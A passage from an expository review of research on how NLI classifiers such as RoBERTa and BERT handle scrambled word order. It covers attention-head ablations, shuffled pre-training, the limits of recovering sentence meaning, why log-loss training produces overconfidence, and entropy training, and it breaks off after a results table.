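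Pham and colleagues searched RoBERTa's 144 attention heads for ones that link similar words in the question and the passage. For each shuffled question, they found the head whose three strongest such links joined the most similar words. They then checked whether that head still linked similar words when the question was in normal order. It did in 1,453 examples, which involved only 15 different heads. Most of the matching took place in the first three layers.

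To test whether these heads matter, the researchers switched them off and ran the classifier on 5,000 examples that it had labelled correctly. The examples were split evenly between the two labels, and all the questions were in normal word order.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy on the 5,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 15 random heads | 97.0 |
| 15 word-matching heads | 75.5 |

Since guessing would give 50%, the classifier lost about half its advantage over chance. This is good evidence that it uses the word-matching heads. It still did much better than chance without them, so it must have had other information as well.

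Without the 15 heads, accuracy was 91% on a random set of passages that contain the answer, but 78% on an equal mix of passages with and without it. This implies about 65% on passages without the answer. Most of the new errors were wrong "yes" answers. If a match simply counted as evidence for "yes", removing the matches should have produced more wrong "no" answers, so the heads must do something more complicated than add to one logit.

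### Fine-tuning on scrambled pairs

If word order contributes little to NLI, a model should be able to learn the task from scrambled examples. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained transformers on one scrambled version of each MNLI training pair and tested them on pairs in normal order. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | RoBERTa, normal training | RoBERTa, scrambled training | BART, normal training | BART, scrambled training |
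|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 90.6 | 87.7 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| SNLI test | 88.3 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 85.9 |
| ANLI round 1 | 45.6 | 36.7 | 45.5 | 33.6 |
| ANLI round 2 | 27.1 | 27.9 | 31.6 | 29.3 |
| ANLI round 3 | 26.8 | 27.1 | 32.7 | 30.9 |

RoBERTa lost only 2.9 points on MNLI but 8.9 on the first round of ANLI, where it fell from 12 points above chance to about three. In the second and third rounds, both models scored below chance even with normal training, so those results provide little evidence about word order.

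The MNLI result shows that the words in fine-tuning examples don't need to be in order. Sinha and colleagues also treat it as further evidence that these models resemble bags of words, but RoBERTa had already learned from 160GB of normal text, and the test sentences were in normal order too. The model could have learned from the scrambled pairs which relations between words matter, then applied its earlier knowledge of word order to the test sentences.

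Measuring how much a model can achieve with words alone would require scrambling the test pairs as well. A model that ignored word order completely would score 87.7% on the scrambled pairs too.

### Pre-training on shuffled text

In a second paper, *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, some of the same researchers removed word order from the pre-training data (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021). They shuffled the words within each sentence of 16GB of books and Wikipedia, trained RoBERTa-base on this text from scratch, and then fine-tuned it on normal text. For comparison, they trained one version on words drawn at random according to their frequency, and another on normal text but without position information.

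The table gives accuracy in percent. PAWS is a paraphrase task like QQP, but the sentences in each pair share most of their words and often differ in word order.

| Pre-training | MNLI | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1 | 91.3 | 94.5 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 82.6 | 91.0 | 89.7 |
| Random words | 71.9 | 85.6 | 58.6 |
| Normal text, no position signal | 63.4 | 87.8 | 57.2 |
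| None | 65.7 | 81.5 | 56.6 |

Shuffling the pre-training text lowered scores by 3.5 points on MNLI and by almost nothing on QQP. Most of the benefit of pre-training therefore seems to come from learning which words occur together in a sentence. This would give a model much better word cues than the simple counts in the worked example, because the model could recognise related words that never appeared together in the NLI training data.

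The PAWS result shows that the model could use more than such cues. After pre-training on shuffled sentences, it reached 89.7%, while a model pre-trained on normal text without a position signal reached only 57.2%. The first model must have learned to use word order during fine-tuning. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning data too, accuracy dropped noticeably on every task except QQP and QNLI.

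Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled text kept some of its order. RoBERTa splits many words into smaller pieces, and the words had been shuffled before they were split. The pieces of each word therefore stayed together in the right order, so learning how neighbouring positions relate was still useful during training. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance.

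They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's vectors for two words in a normal sentence, which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the shuffled model and 50% for the model without a position signal. But the first two models receive every word's position as part of their input, so the test may mainly show that this information survives to the last layer, rather than that the shuffled model has learned English word order.

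Their results on harder tasks are more convincing. Pre-training on shuffled text lowered scores by an average of only 1.75 points on two of these tasks, similar to the earlier losses, but by 8.1 points on a group of more context-sensitive tasks. One of that group was WinoGrande, where a model must work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Accuracy on it fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, with chance at 50%. WinoGrande was filtered to remove examples that simple word associations could solve, so the small losses on MNLI and QQP probably reflect how much of those tasks a model can solve with word associations, rather than a general ability to do without word order.

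## How much of a sentence can be recovered from its scrambled words

Some confidence on scrambled text is justified, because the words of a sentence often leave little doubt about what it meant. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) tested a fine-tuned BERT model on MNLI. BERT scored 83.7% on normal text and 65.5% with the words in random order. It scored 79.4% when GPT-2, an early generative language model, first put the scrambled words into a likely order. The words therefore contained much more evidence about the label than BERT could use on its own.

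### The right entropy for a scrambled pair

If the new order is random, a scrambled pair contains no information about the original beyond its words. The best possible output gives each label y the probability

P(y | b) = Σₛ P(s | b) P(y | s)

where b is the bag of words, s runs over all the sentence pairs that those words could form, and P(s | b) is how likely each of them is to be the original. The right benchmark for average entropy is then H(label | bag of words), the uncertainty about the label that remains when the words are known but their order is not. This equals ln 3, the entropy of an even split, only if the three labels are equally common and the words contain no evidence about them.

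For example, an intact premise might describe boats lying within feet of some bars, while the scrambled hypothesis contains the words "bars", "boats", "close" and "to". The obvious order is "boats close to bars", but "bars close to boats" means practically the same thing. The label is entailment either way, so the entropy should be near zero.

The premise "dog bites man" could be paired with a hypothesis that has the same three words in an unknown order. The premise entails "dog bites man" but not "man bites dog", which annotators would probably label a contradiction. If the two orders are equally likely, the right output is a probability of 0.50 for each label, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. If "dog bites man" is nine times as likely, the right output is 0.90 for entailment and 0.10 for contradiction, with an entropy of 0.33 nats.

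*Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses* (Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues, 2022) combined human judgements with computational experiments and found that in most simple clauses the words alone make clear who did what, so grammatical cues to the subject are redundant.

### An estimate for SNLI

In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) provide figures for a rough estimate of the benchmark. They fine-tuned BERT-base on several altered versions of SNLI and tested each model on held-out pairs with the same alteration. They then compared the log probability each model assigned to the gold label with that from a model trained on empty input. The difference, in bits, is the information about the label that BERT can extract from that version.

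The table shows their results averaged over the three labels. The last column is log₂ 3 (about 1.58 bits) minus each average, converted to nats.

| Input to BERT | Usable information (bits) | Remaining uncertainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Premise only | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| Only the words that both sentences share | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Both sentences, shuffled | 1.11 | 0.33 |
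| Both sentences, normal order | 1.19 | 0.28 |

Shuffling removed only about 6% of the usable information. The benchmark for scrambled SNLI pairs is therefore about 0.33 nats, less than a third of ln 3. It could be lower, because a better model might extract more from the same words.

A well-calibrated classifier with an average entropy of 0.33 nats could have an average confidence of up to 92%. The RoBERTa model of Gupta and colleagues had an average confidence of 92.5% on shuffled SNLI hypotheses, which is roughly what the words could support. But it had trained only on normal text, and it changed its label for 19% of the hypotheses. If its accuracy fell in the way assumed earlier for MNLI, it was right about 75% of the time, so its confidence was much too high for its accuracy.

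### Putting the words back in order

Whitammer and colleagues wanted to know how often a sentence's words alone determine their order. Their search procedure starts from a random order, cuts the text at three to five places and rearranges the pieces. GPT-2 computes the probability of each rearrangement, and the search keeps the most probable one if it is more probable than the current text. The search stops after 128 steps without improvement. To choose the cuts, the procedure uses GPT-2's next-word probabilities as distances between words and looks for shorter routes through all of them, as in the travelling salesman problem.

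The search restores short sentences much better than long ones. BLEU measures the share of short word sequences that match the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. For Wikipedia sentences without punctuation, it was 77 at five to nine words but 31 at 40 to 49 words. Three people compared 250 reordered Wikipedia sentences with the originals. For sentences under 20 words, they rated more than half as similar or identical in meaning.

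The most probable order can also reverse the meaning. The search rearranged the words of "Let's make a bet: winner owes loser 50 dollars" into a bet in which the loser pays the winner.

For the classification tests, Whitammer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on normal text and reordered only the test data, treating the two sentences of a pair separately. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for CoLA, the grammar task, for which it gives a correlation multiplied by 100.

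| Task | Normal order | Random order | Reordered with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| CoLA | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |

On MNLI, reordering recovered 14 of the 18 points BERT had lost. CoLA is an expected exception, since many of its sentences have no grammatical order to restore.

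Whitammer and colleagues conclude that word order "encodes surprisingly little information" beyond the bag of words. They attribute at least 95% of the accuracy on the entailment tasks and 94% on SST-2 to bags of words. These percentages include the accuracy available from guessing. With the words reordered, BERT still kept 91% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI and 86% on SST-2.

The procedure starts with only the scrambled words, so a classifier can achieve at least 79.4% on MNLI from them. This is well above the 64.8% of the simple bag-of-words classifier from 2017, which had learned much less about English.

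Even if RoBERTa-base could restore every shuffled hypothesis perfectly, it would only return to its normal MNLI accuracy of 87.3%, so its average confidence of 94.9% would still be too high.

### Mutual information between a sentence and its scrambled version

If models keep their labels because the original order is easy to infer, they should do so more often for sentences that are easier to restore. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, tested this with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

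PMI(s; t) = log₂ [p(s | t) / p(s)]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a sentence s and a scrambled version t measures how much more probable s becomes once t is known. Its average over all sentences and shuffles is the mutual information between original and scrambled sentences.

Chen and colleagues estimated p(s) with T5, a pre-trained transformer. To estimate p(s | t), they trained another T5 to restore scrambled text, using 100,000 Wikipedia sentences with six shuffles of each. They tested this second model on two kinds of artificial sentences. It restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", which have only one sensible order. It restored 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John", in which either person could be the subject and guessing would be right about half the time.

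They then shuffled the text of examples that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in seven tasks, and recorded whether its labels stayed the same. They used a regression to relate this consistency to PMI, adjusting for sentence length. The average effect was positive, with a coefficient of 1.87 and an interval from −0.09 to 3.67. Chen and colleagues call the effect strong, although the interval just includes zero.

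On SST-2 and MRPC, RoBERTa's consistency hardly varied with PMI. It rose most steeply with PMI on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and on COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects. On RTE, consistency was close to random for sentences with low PMI. The flat result on SST-2 could be because one word often decides the label.

However, PMI is not a direct measure of how easily the order can be recovered. If shuffling makes every order equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

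p(s | t) = p(s) / p(b)

where p(b) is the combined probability of all sentences with the same words. The exact PMI is therefore −log₂ p(b), which depends on how unusual the words are and not on which order is more likely. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same PMI, even though the first is much easier to recover. A better measure would be p(s | t) itself.

Exact PMI also can't be negative, because p(b) is at most 1. But Chen and colleagues found many negative values, which must come from errors in the two models' estimates. These errors contain some information about recovery, since estimated PMI is low when the reordering model gives the original sentence a low probability. In one such case, the original said that the figure for consumers who found jobs hard to find had jumped to 32, and the model reordered it as "32 consumers who are said to be difficult to find jobs jumped".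 The regression is therefore some evidence that recoverable order matters, but the strength of the effect is hard to interpret.

### Surviving word pairs and typical neighbours

A shuffle sometimes leaves neighboring words together by chance, which could help a model recover the original. Sinha and colleagues measured this with BLEU-2, which counts matching single words and word pairs. The transformers gave the gold label more often to scrambled versions that kept more pairs. But even in the lowest range, with a BLEU-2 of at most 0.15 out of 1, they gave it to 66%, twice the chance rate. Surviving pairs therefore explain only a small part of why the models accept scrambled versions.

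They also looked at parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. For each word, they found which parts of speech most often occur near it in the training data, then checked how many of these were near it in the scrambled sentence. For example, a word scores 0.75 if three of its four most typical neighbours are nearby. They averaged the scores of the words in the sentence and divided the result by the original sentence's score.

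All three transformers accepted more scrambled versions when this ratio was higher. For InferSent, the BiLSTM and the convolutional network, acceptance stayed level or fell. Sinha and colleagues speculate that the transformers noisily reconstruct the sentence from knowledge of which kinds of words go together.

The pattern fits that idea, but it also has a simpler explanation. A scrambled sentence in which adjectives happen to be near nouns looks more like ordinary text, so it may disrupt a transformer less even if the transformer reconstructs nothing. The level results for the older networks and their higher P^c on MNLI both suggest that these networks respond less to local order.

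### How well people do

Sinha and colleagues had two NLI experts, one of them a linguist, label 200 scrambled MNLI pairs. One expert was right on 58% and the other on 38%. RoBERTa had given the gold label to all 200, but only because the researchers had selected scrambled versions that it labelled correctly. It had mislabelled half of the pairs in their normal word order.

For a fairer comparison, the last row of the table gives RoBERTa's estimated accuracy on unselected shuffles of the same mixture, calculated from its average acceptance rates on MNLI (P^c and P^f). All figures are percentages.

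| | All pairs | Pairs RoBERTa had right in normal order | Pairs RoBERTa had wrong in normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 58.1 | 64.9 | 51.5 |
| Second expert | 37.8 | 41.1 | 34.9 |
| RoBERTa, selected shuffles | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RoBERTa, unselected shuffles (estimate) | 54.5 | 70.7 | 38.3 |

On this estimate, RoBERTa falls between the two experts, close to the better one, so the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that experts do "much worse than RoBERTa" on scrambled text in general. It also can't establish how well experts usually do, because it tested only two people and their scores differed by 20 points.

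Crowd workers in a study by Gupta and colleagues scored 35% on altered NLI examples. This score is a poor guide to the effect of shuffling, because only 150 of the 450 examples had a hypothesis with its original words in a new order.

People are good at repairing small errors in word order. Chen and colleagues cite reading research on this, including a 2018 study by Mirault, Snell and Grainger titled "You that read wrong again!". Many readers don't notice at first that two words in that title are swapped. But a full shuffle is a much larger disturbance. Sinha and colleagues cite the sentence superiority effect, the finding that people identify and remember words more easily in a normal sentence than in a jumbled one.

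People may give up on a scrambled sentence that still contains plenty of evidence about its label, so human accuracy is not a good estimate of H(label | bag of words). The GPT-2 search tries thousands of word orders, and BERT reached 79.4% accuracy on the resulting sentences, close to the crowd workers' 77% on normal text.

### When word order changes the answer

A classifier could give scrambled text the same label as the original by roughly recovering the word order or by relying on word cues, including matches between the two texts when the input is a pair. Both methods give the same answer when the words have only one sensible meaning, but different answers when the words can form two sensible sentences with different labels. A classifier that relies on word cues would treat both sentences alike, with equal confidence. One that uses word order should tell them apart and be unsure when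 the words are scrambled.

In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set of such cases, called HANS. For example, the premise might be "The judge thanked the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer thanked the judge". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the premise doesn't entail it. Gupta and colleagues summarise the result as showing that neural models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share their words. This fits the view that models rely on word cues better than the view that they recover word order, because these sentences are already in order and the classifier only has to use that order.

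RoBERTa also predicted entailment for 90.5% of MNLI pairs when Gupta and colleagues replaced the hypothesis with a copy of the premise whose words had been sorted. This result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Every sentence entails itself, so a classifier that restored the word order would predict entailment too.

Pham and colleagues swapped two random nouns in one sentence of each example and left the rest in order. The table gives the averages for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

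| Task | Labels kept, full shuffle (%) | Labels kept, noun swap (%) | Confidence, normal | Confidence, noun swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.7 | 85.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| QQP | 83.2 | 86.9 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| MRPC | 83.9 | 96.5 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| SST-2 | 84.0 | 97.8 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| QNLI | 89.4 | 94.3 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CoLA | 50.7 | 71.8 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The models' confidence fell by at most two points. On the two paraphrase tasks, QQP and MRPC, a swap that changes the meaning should turn many paraphrases into non-paraphrases. Half of the examples were originally paraphrases, so the models relabeled at most 26% of the paraphrases in QQP and 7% in MRPC.

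Pham and colleagues treat the swap as a harder test than shuffling because it keeps the grammar intact while often changing the meaning. In their example, though, swapping "marijuana" and "cancer" in "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" leaves the original easy to guess, and a classifier that corrected the mistake would also keep its label. Many random swaps, such as exchanging two items in a list, make no difference to the meaning. The result rules out careful reading of the altered sentence in most cases, but the classifier could be either relying on word cues or recovering the original sentence.

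Pre-trained transformers can nevertheless use word order in unusual sentences. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, examined BERT's and GPT-2's internal vectors for sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef", where the words suggest the wrong subject. The early layers mostly reflected the words' usual grammatical roles, but word order was crucial in the later layers. RoBERTa's score of 94.5% on the paraphrase task PAWS showed that it can also learn to use word order in a classification task.

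Restoring a missing word order is harder than using one that is present, though, and BERT's MNLI scores suggest that it does little restoring. Reordering the words with the GPT-2 search beforehand raised BERT's accuracy by 14 points, but it would hardly have helped if BERT could recover the order about as well itself. Without the reordering, BERT scored 65.5%, almost the same as the simple bag-of-words classifier's 64.8%. Word cues therefore better explain most of the labels that BERT gets right on scrambled MNLI pairs, even though many of the sentences can be recovered from their words.

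## Why training produces confident answers on meaningless input

Word cues and recoverable word order help explain which label a classifier gives a scrambled pair. They don't explain why RoBERTa-base gives that label an average probability of about 95% when, by the earlier estimate, the label matches the gold label only about 71% of the time. Part of this gap probably comes from training. The usual loss function pushes a classifier towards higher confidence on normal sentences, and nothing in the training data would lower its confidence on scrambled ones.

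### How log loss raises confidence

Fine-tuning minimises the log loss, which for one training pair is −ln p, where p is the probability of the gold label. Suppose the gold label's logit exceeds each of the other two by a margin m. Then

p = 1 / (1 + 2e⁻ᵐ) and loss = ln(1 + 2e⁻ᵐ)

| Margin m | Probability of the gold label | Log loss | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
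| 2 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.965 | 0.036 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 | 0.006 |

The prediction is correct whenever the margin is positive, but the loss never reaches zero. Its derivative with respect to the gold label's logit is p − 1, which is negative at any finite margin, so training keeps pushing that logit up, though more and more weakly. Guo and colleagues explain that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident.

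With unlimited data, log loss is lowest when a model predicts the true probabilities, so overconfidence raises it. A pair that splits annotators three to two should get 0.6 and 0.4. But an NLI training set normally gives each pair a single gold label, and a large network can fit those labels individually. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) lists overfitting among the reasons such losses can still lead to poor calibration.

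Guo and colleagues observed the effect in a 110-layer image classifier with 100 labels. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its log loss on test images rose because the probabilities it assigned were getting worse. The entropy of its outputs also fell steadily. In a similar network, calibration kept improving as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) increased well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. This fits the explanation, since smaller weights tend to produce smaller margins, but Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality.

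Their classifier trained for hundreds of passes through the data, whereas Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for only three. Three passes were apparently enough to make RoBERTa overconfident, since its average confidence on normal MNLI pairs was already 11 points above its accuracy.

### From normal sentences to scrambled ones

Training that increases logits on normal text can also increase them on scrambled text, because the network uses the same weights for both. Suppose training triples the weights and biases of the label layer, which triples every logit. For a normal pair whose top logit exceeds each of the other two by 2, the top probability rises from 0.79 to 0.995. For a scrambled pair with a margin of 1, it rises from 0.58 to 0.91, even though no scrambled pair contributed to the loss. Real training also changes the other layers, so this example is simplified.

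The loss is also the same for any two classifiers that give the same outputs on the training pairs, even if their outputs on scrambled sentences differ. Image classifiers with the same accuracy on photographs can differ greatly in their confidence on noise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained two networks to sort photographs into ten classes. Both had a test error of 8.87% and an average confidence of about 0.95 on test photographs. On noise images, the first had an average confidence of 0.83 and the second 0.10, which is an even split over the ten classes. The only difference in training was an extra term in the second network's loss that penalised confidence on noise.

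Half of these noise images were training photographs with their pixels shuffled, a rough visual counterpart of scrambled sentences. The other half were random pixels. Hein and colleagues smoothed both kinds.

Log loss may also explain why the older networks tested by Sinha and colleagues had higher entropy than the transformers. Scaling up all the logits lowers the loss on pairs that a model labels correctly but raises it on the others. Large logits therefore reduce the loss less when a model mislabels many training pairs. InferSent had low accuracy on MNLI and probably mislabeled many training pairs too, while a large pre-trained transformer can fit most of the training labels. This explanation is untested because Sinha and colleagues don't report training accuracy.

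### ReLU networks far from their data

Hein and colleagues proved that a common type of network becomes arbitrarily confident on inputs far enough from its training data. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input x plus a constant:

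f(x) = Vx + a

As x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. There, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α, unless two rows of V are identical. For example, if the three logits are 0.5α, 0.2α and 0, the top probability is 0.43 at α = 1, 0.95 at α = 10 and 0.997 at α = 20. For almost any starting input, the top probability approaches 1. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because a large enough α cancels the effect of any fixed temperature.

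Hein and colleagues confirmed the result by scaling up the pixel values of noise images until each network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28 for one trained on house numbers.

They also showed that this behaviour depends on the type of network. In a radial basis function network, the logits depend on how close the input is to stored training examples. When the input is far from all of them, the logits shrink towards zero and the probabilities approach an even split.

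The theorem doesn't apply directly to scrambled text. It requires input values that can grow without limit, but scrambling a sentence only changes which word vectors are combined with which position vectors. BERT and RoBERTa also apply layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, so multiplying all the input vectors by ten would leave the output almost unchanged. Attention also multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so a transformer isn't piecewise linear like a ReLU network.

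Hein and colleagues point out a similar limitation for images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. On noise images within that range, their four ordinarily trained networks had average confidences between 0.46 and 0.83. These values are far above an even split across classes but below the 0.95 that RoBERTa reached on shuffled hypotheses.

Normalisation limits the size of a transformer's logits, but the limit still allows near-certainty on normal sentences. Ordinary training does not ensure that the gaps between logits shrink when the words are out of order. The ReLU theorem is therefore best taken as a warning against using softmax confidence to measure how familiar an input is, rather than as an explanation of RoBERTa's behaviour.

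### The overthinking explanation

Sinha and colleagues suggest a different cause. They write that the transformers' high confidence "can be attributed to the *overthinking* phenomenon", but they don't test this, and neither of the two works they cite for it used scrambled text.

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, define overthinking as reaching the correct label before the final layer. They added six internal classifiers at different depths of several convolutional image networks to follow each prediction through the layers. One network misclassified 41% of the test images. For 16 of those 41 percentage points, at least one internal classifier had chosen the correct label before later layers replaced it with a wrong one.

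These results mainly concern changes of label. In Kaya and colleagues' work, correct early answers that later became wrong had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct answers. The network was unsure about these images in its earlier layers, which doesn't explain why a model would be certain about meaningless input in its final output. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022) likewise defines overthinking as a possible loss of performance at a later layer, without mentioning excess confidence.

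In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) attached a classifier to each of ALBERT's 12 layers and tested the model on the paraphrase task MRPC. As more layers contributed, the entropy of the predictions fell, but the error rate began to rise after the tenth layer. The last layers were therefore more confident but less accurate, at least on this small dataset of unscrambled sentences.

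Zhou and colleagues tried to limit overthinking by stopping the computation once the predicted label had stayed the same for six layers in a row. This raised ALBERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.6% to 85.1% but lowered BERT's from 84.5% to 83.6%. They suspect that BERT did worse because pre-training never connects its middle layers to an output layer. Whatever the reason, BERT's later layers helped its accuracy more than they hurt it.

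The ALBERT result shows that confidence increases in later layers, but it doesn't explain why. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier at every layer with log loss and gave the later ones more weight, so that loss could also have caused the entropy to fall. Sinha and colleagues found similar entropy on scrambled pairs for DistilBERT, which has six layers, and RoBERTa-large, which has 24. This is further evidence against depth as the main cause.

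A direct test would be to attach a classifier to every layer of an NLI model and compare the classifiers' output entropy on normal and scrambled pairs. If overthinking were responsible for the overconfidence, entropy on the scrambled pairs should be high at the early layers and low at the late ones.

### Removing words until one or two remain

If training is partly responsible, models should also be confident about other kinds of broken input, and the problem shouldn't be limited to transformers. Feng and colleagues deleted unimportant words from the inputs of three models. Hypotheses for BiMPM, a recurrent NLI model, shrank to an average of 1.5 words. Questions shrank to an average of 2.3 words both for a recurrent model that answers questions about a paragraph and for a model that answers questions about a picture. Confidence fell slightly for the paragraph model and rose for the picture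 model.

In one paragraph, the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. When asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the model correctly chose Stanford and gave the start of its answer a probability of 0.90. Feng and colleagues then deleted "Broncos" from the question, which made it apply equally well to both teams. A probability of about one half would have been reasonable, but the model's probability rose to 0.92.

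Feng and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to training with log loss, which does nothing to lower a model's confidence on meaningless input. They also tested whether the problem appears only late in training, when the logits have had time to grow. Versions of the paragraph model saved after each pass through the data gave similar results, so the overconfidence doesn't seem to require long training after the model gets the labels right. The lack of unanswerable questions in the training data may matter more.

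Word cues are probably involved too. Feng and colleagues gave 150 of the shortened SNLI hypotheses to a different NLI model, which chose the same label as BiMPM for 81.3% of them. Agreement this high would be unlikely if the shortened hypotheses worked only because of quirks in BiMPM, so the remaining words must have contained cues that both models had learned from the dataset.

### Dropped, repeated, replaced and machine-generated text

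Gupta and colleagues altered MNLI hypotheses in ways that changed RoBERTa's labels much more often than shuffling did. They deleted the half of the tokens that mattered least to the prediction, or replaced them with random tokens or copies of the most important ones. For example, "Nash had too many nasty pictures on Instagram" became "too had had too many many inst inst". RoBERTa predicted "neutral" with a probability of 0.998 for both versions.

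They also trained a simple statistical translation system for each label to turn premises into hypotheses. The output was mostly ungrammatical, and crowd workers judged 80% of it incomprehensible. For a premise about a continuing cycle of activity, the system produced the hypothesis "The relationship of this is not a thing in the beginning," and RoBERTa predicted entailment with probability 0.95.

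The table's last column gives the lowest average confidence the changed predictions could have had. As in the earlier calculation for shuffled text, this minimum occurs if every unchanged prediction had 100% confidence. All figures are percentages for RoBERTa-base.

| Hypothesis | Agreement | Average confidence | Minimum for changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 79.4 | 94.9 | 75 |
| Half the tokens dropped | 69.4 | 94.0 | 80 |
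| Half replaced with random tokens | 63.0 | 94.8 | 86 |
| Half replaced with repeated tokens | 49.7 | 90.5 | 81 |
| Machine-generated | 57.0 | 95.1 | 88 |

With repeated tokens, RoBERTa changed its label for about half the pairs, but its average confidence was only eight points lower than on normal text. It had mislabeled 12.7% of the pairs on normal text. Even if the changes had corrected all of those errors and the 49.7% of labels that stayed the same were all correct, RoBERTa would have matched the gold label for only 62.4% of pairs. Its average confidence was therefore at least 28 points higher than its accuracy against the gold labels.

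A surviving cue or a recovered sentence could justify high confidence if it still supported the original label. When the label changes, that evidence has disappeared or been outweighed, so confidence should fall as such changes become common. RoBERTa's confidence hardly fell, which suggests that it comes largely from training and depends only weakly on the evidence in the input.

The altered words could still determine which new label RoBERTa chooses. A random replacement might be a cue for contradiction, and repeating an important word might strengthen its effect. But such cues are too unreliable to justify an average confidence of 80% or more. The most plausible explanation is that the words favor one label, and the large logits learned in training turn even a modest advantage into near-certainty.

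With repeated tokens, average confidence fell to 79% for BERT-large but only to 93% for RoBERTa-large. Both models were fine-tuned to minimise the same kind of loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine how confident a model will be on broken text.

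## Training models to be unsure about scrambled sentences

Adding scrambled sentences to the training data can remove most of a classifier's confidence on them. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to give high-entropy outputs on scrambled pairs. Its Ω_max on MNLI fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while its accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91%. But a classifier could get these results by learning to recognise scrambling while still relying on word cues in normal sentences. The few tests that can distinguish this from greater use of word order show only partial gains in the use of word order.

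### Entropy training

The usual log loss gives a model no reason to be unsure about scrambled text. Entropy training supplies one by changing the loss. At each step, the training program

1. computes the log loss on some normal pairs,
2. runs the model on scrambled pairs and computes the entropy of each output,
3. subtracts λ times the average entropy from the log loss, and
4. adjusts the model's weights to reduce the result.

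The full loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ) − λ (1/M) Σⱼ H(p(· | x̃ⱼ))

where the N normal pairs xᵢ have gold labels yᵢ, and the M scrambled pairs x̃ⱼ need no labels. The number λ sets how much the entropy counts.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model outputs (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) for a scrambled pair. Changing the output to an even split raises the entropy from 0.23 to 1.10 nats, which lowers the loss by 0.087. Raising the gold label's probability on a normal pair from 0.87 to 0.95 would lower the loss by about the same amount.

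Two of the papers print this loss with the wrong signs. Gupta and colleagues add the entropy term to a loss that training minimises, which would reward certainty on invalid input. The formula from Sinha and colleagues minimises the sum of the entropy and the log probability of the gold labels, so it would also reward wrong answers on normal pairs. Replacing "minimise" with "maximise" in that formula corrects both terms. These are probably printing errors, because Gupta and colleagues report that confidence on invalid input fell considerably, as they intended.

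Gupta and colleagues continued training their fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with λ = 0.1, since larger values tended to reduce accuracy on normal text. They made invalid examples from half of the training data, using all nine of their alterations. Afterwards, average agreement on invalid inputs was 35%, close to the one third expected by chance. Accuracy on normal MNLI pairs fell from 87.3% to 86.1%.

### What an Ω_max of one third means

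Sinha and colleagues used one scrambled copy of each MNLI training pair. The table gives their results for RoBERTa-large in percent.

| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, entropy training | Ω_max, ordinary training | Ω_max, entropy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 90.5 | 90.8 | 98.4 | 32.8 |
| SNLI test | 88.2 | 88.8 | 98.3 | 32.9 |
| ANLI round 1 | 45.6 | 47.0 | 89.0 | 33.3 |
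| ANLI round 2 | 27.1 | 25.8 | 88.0 | 33.3 |
| ANLI round 3 | 26.8 | 24.3 | 89.2 | 33.4 |

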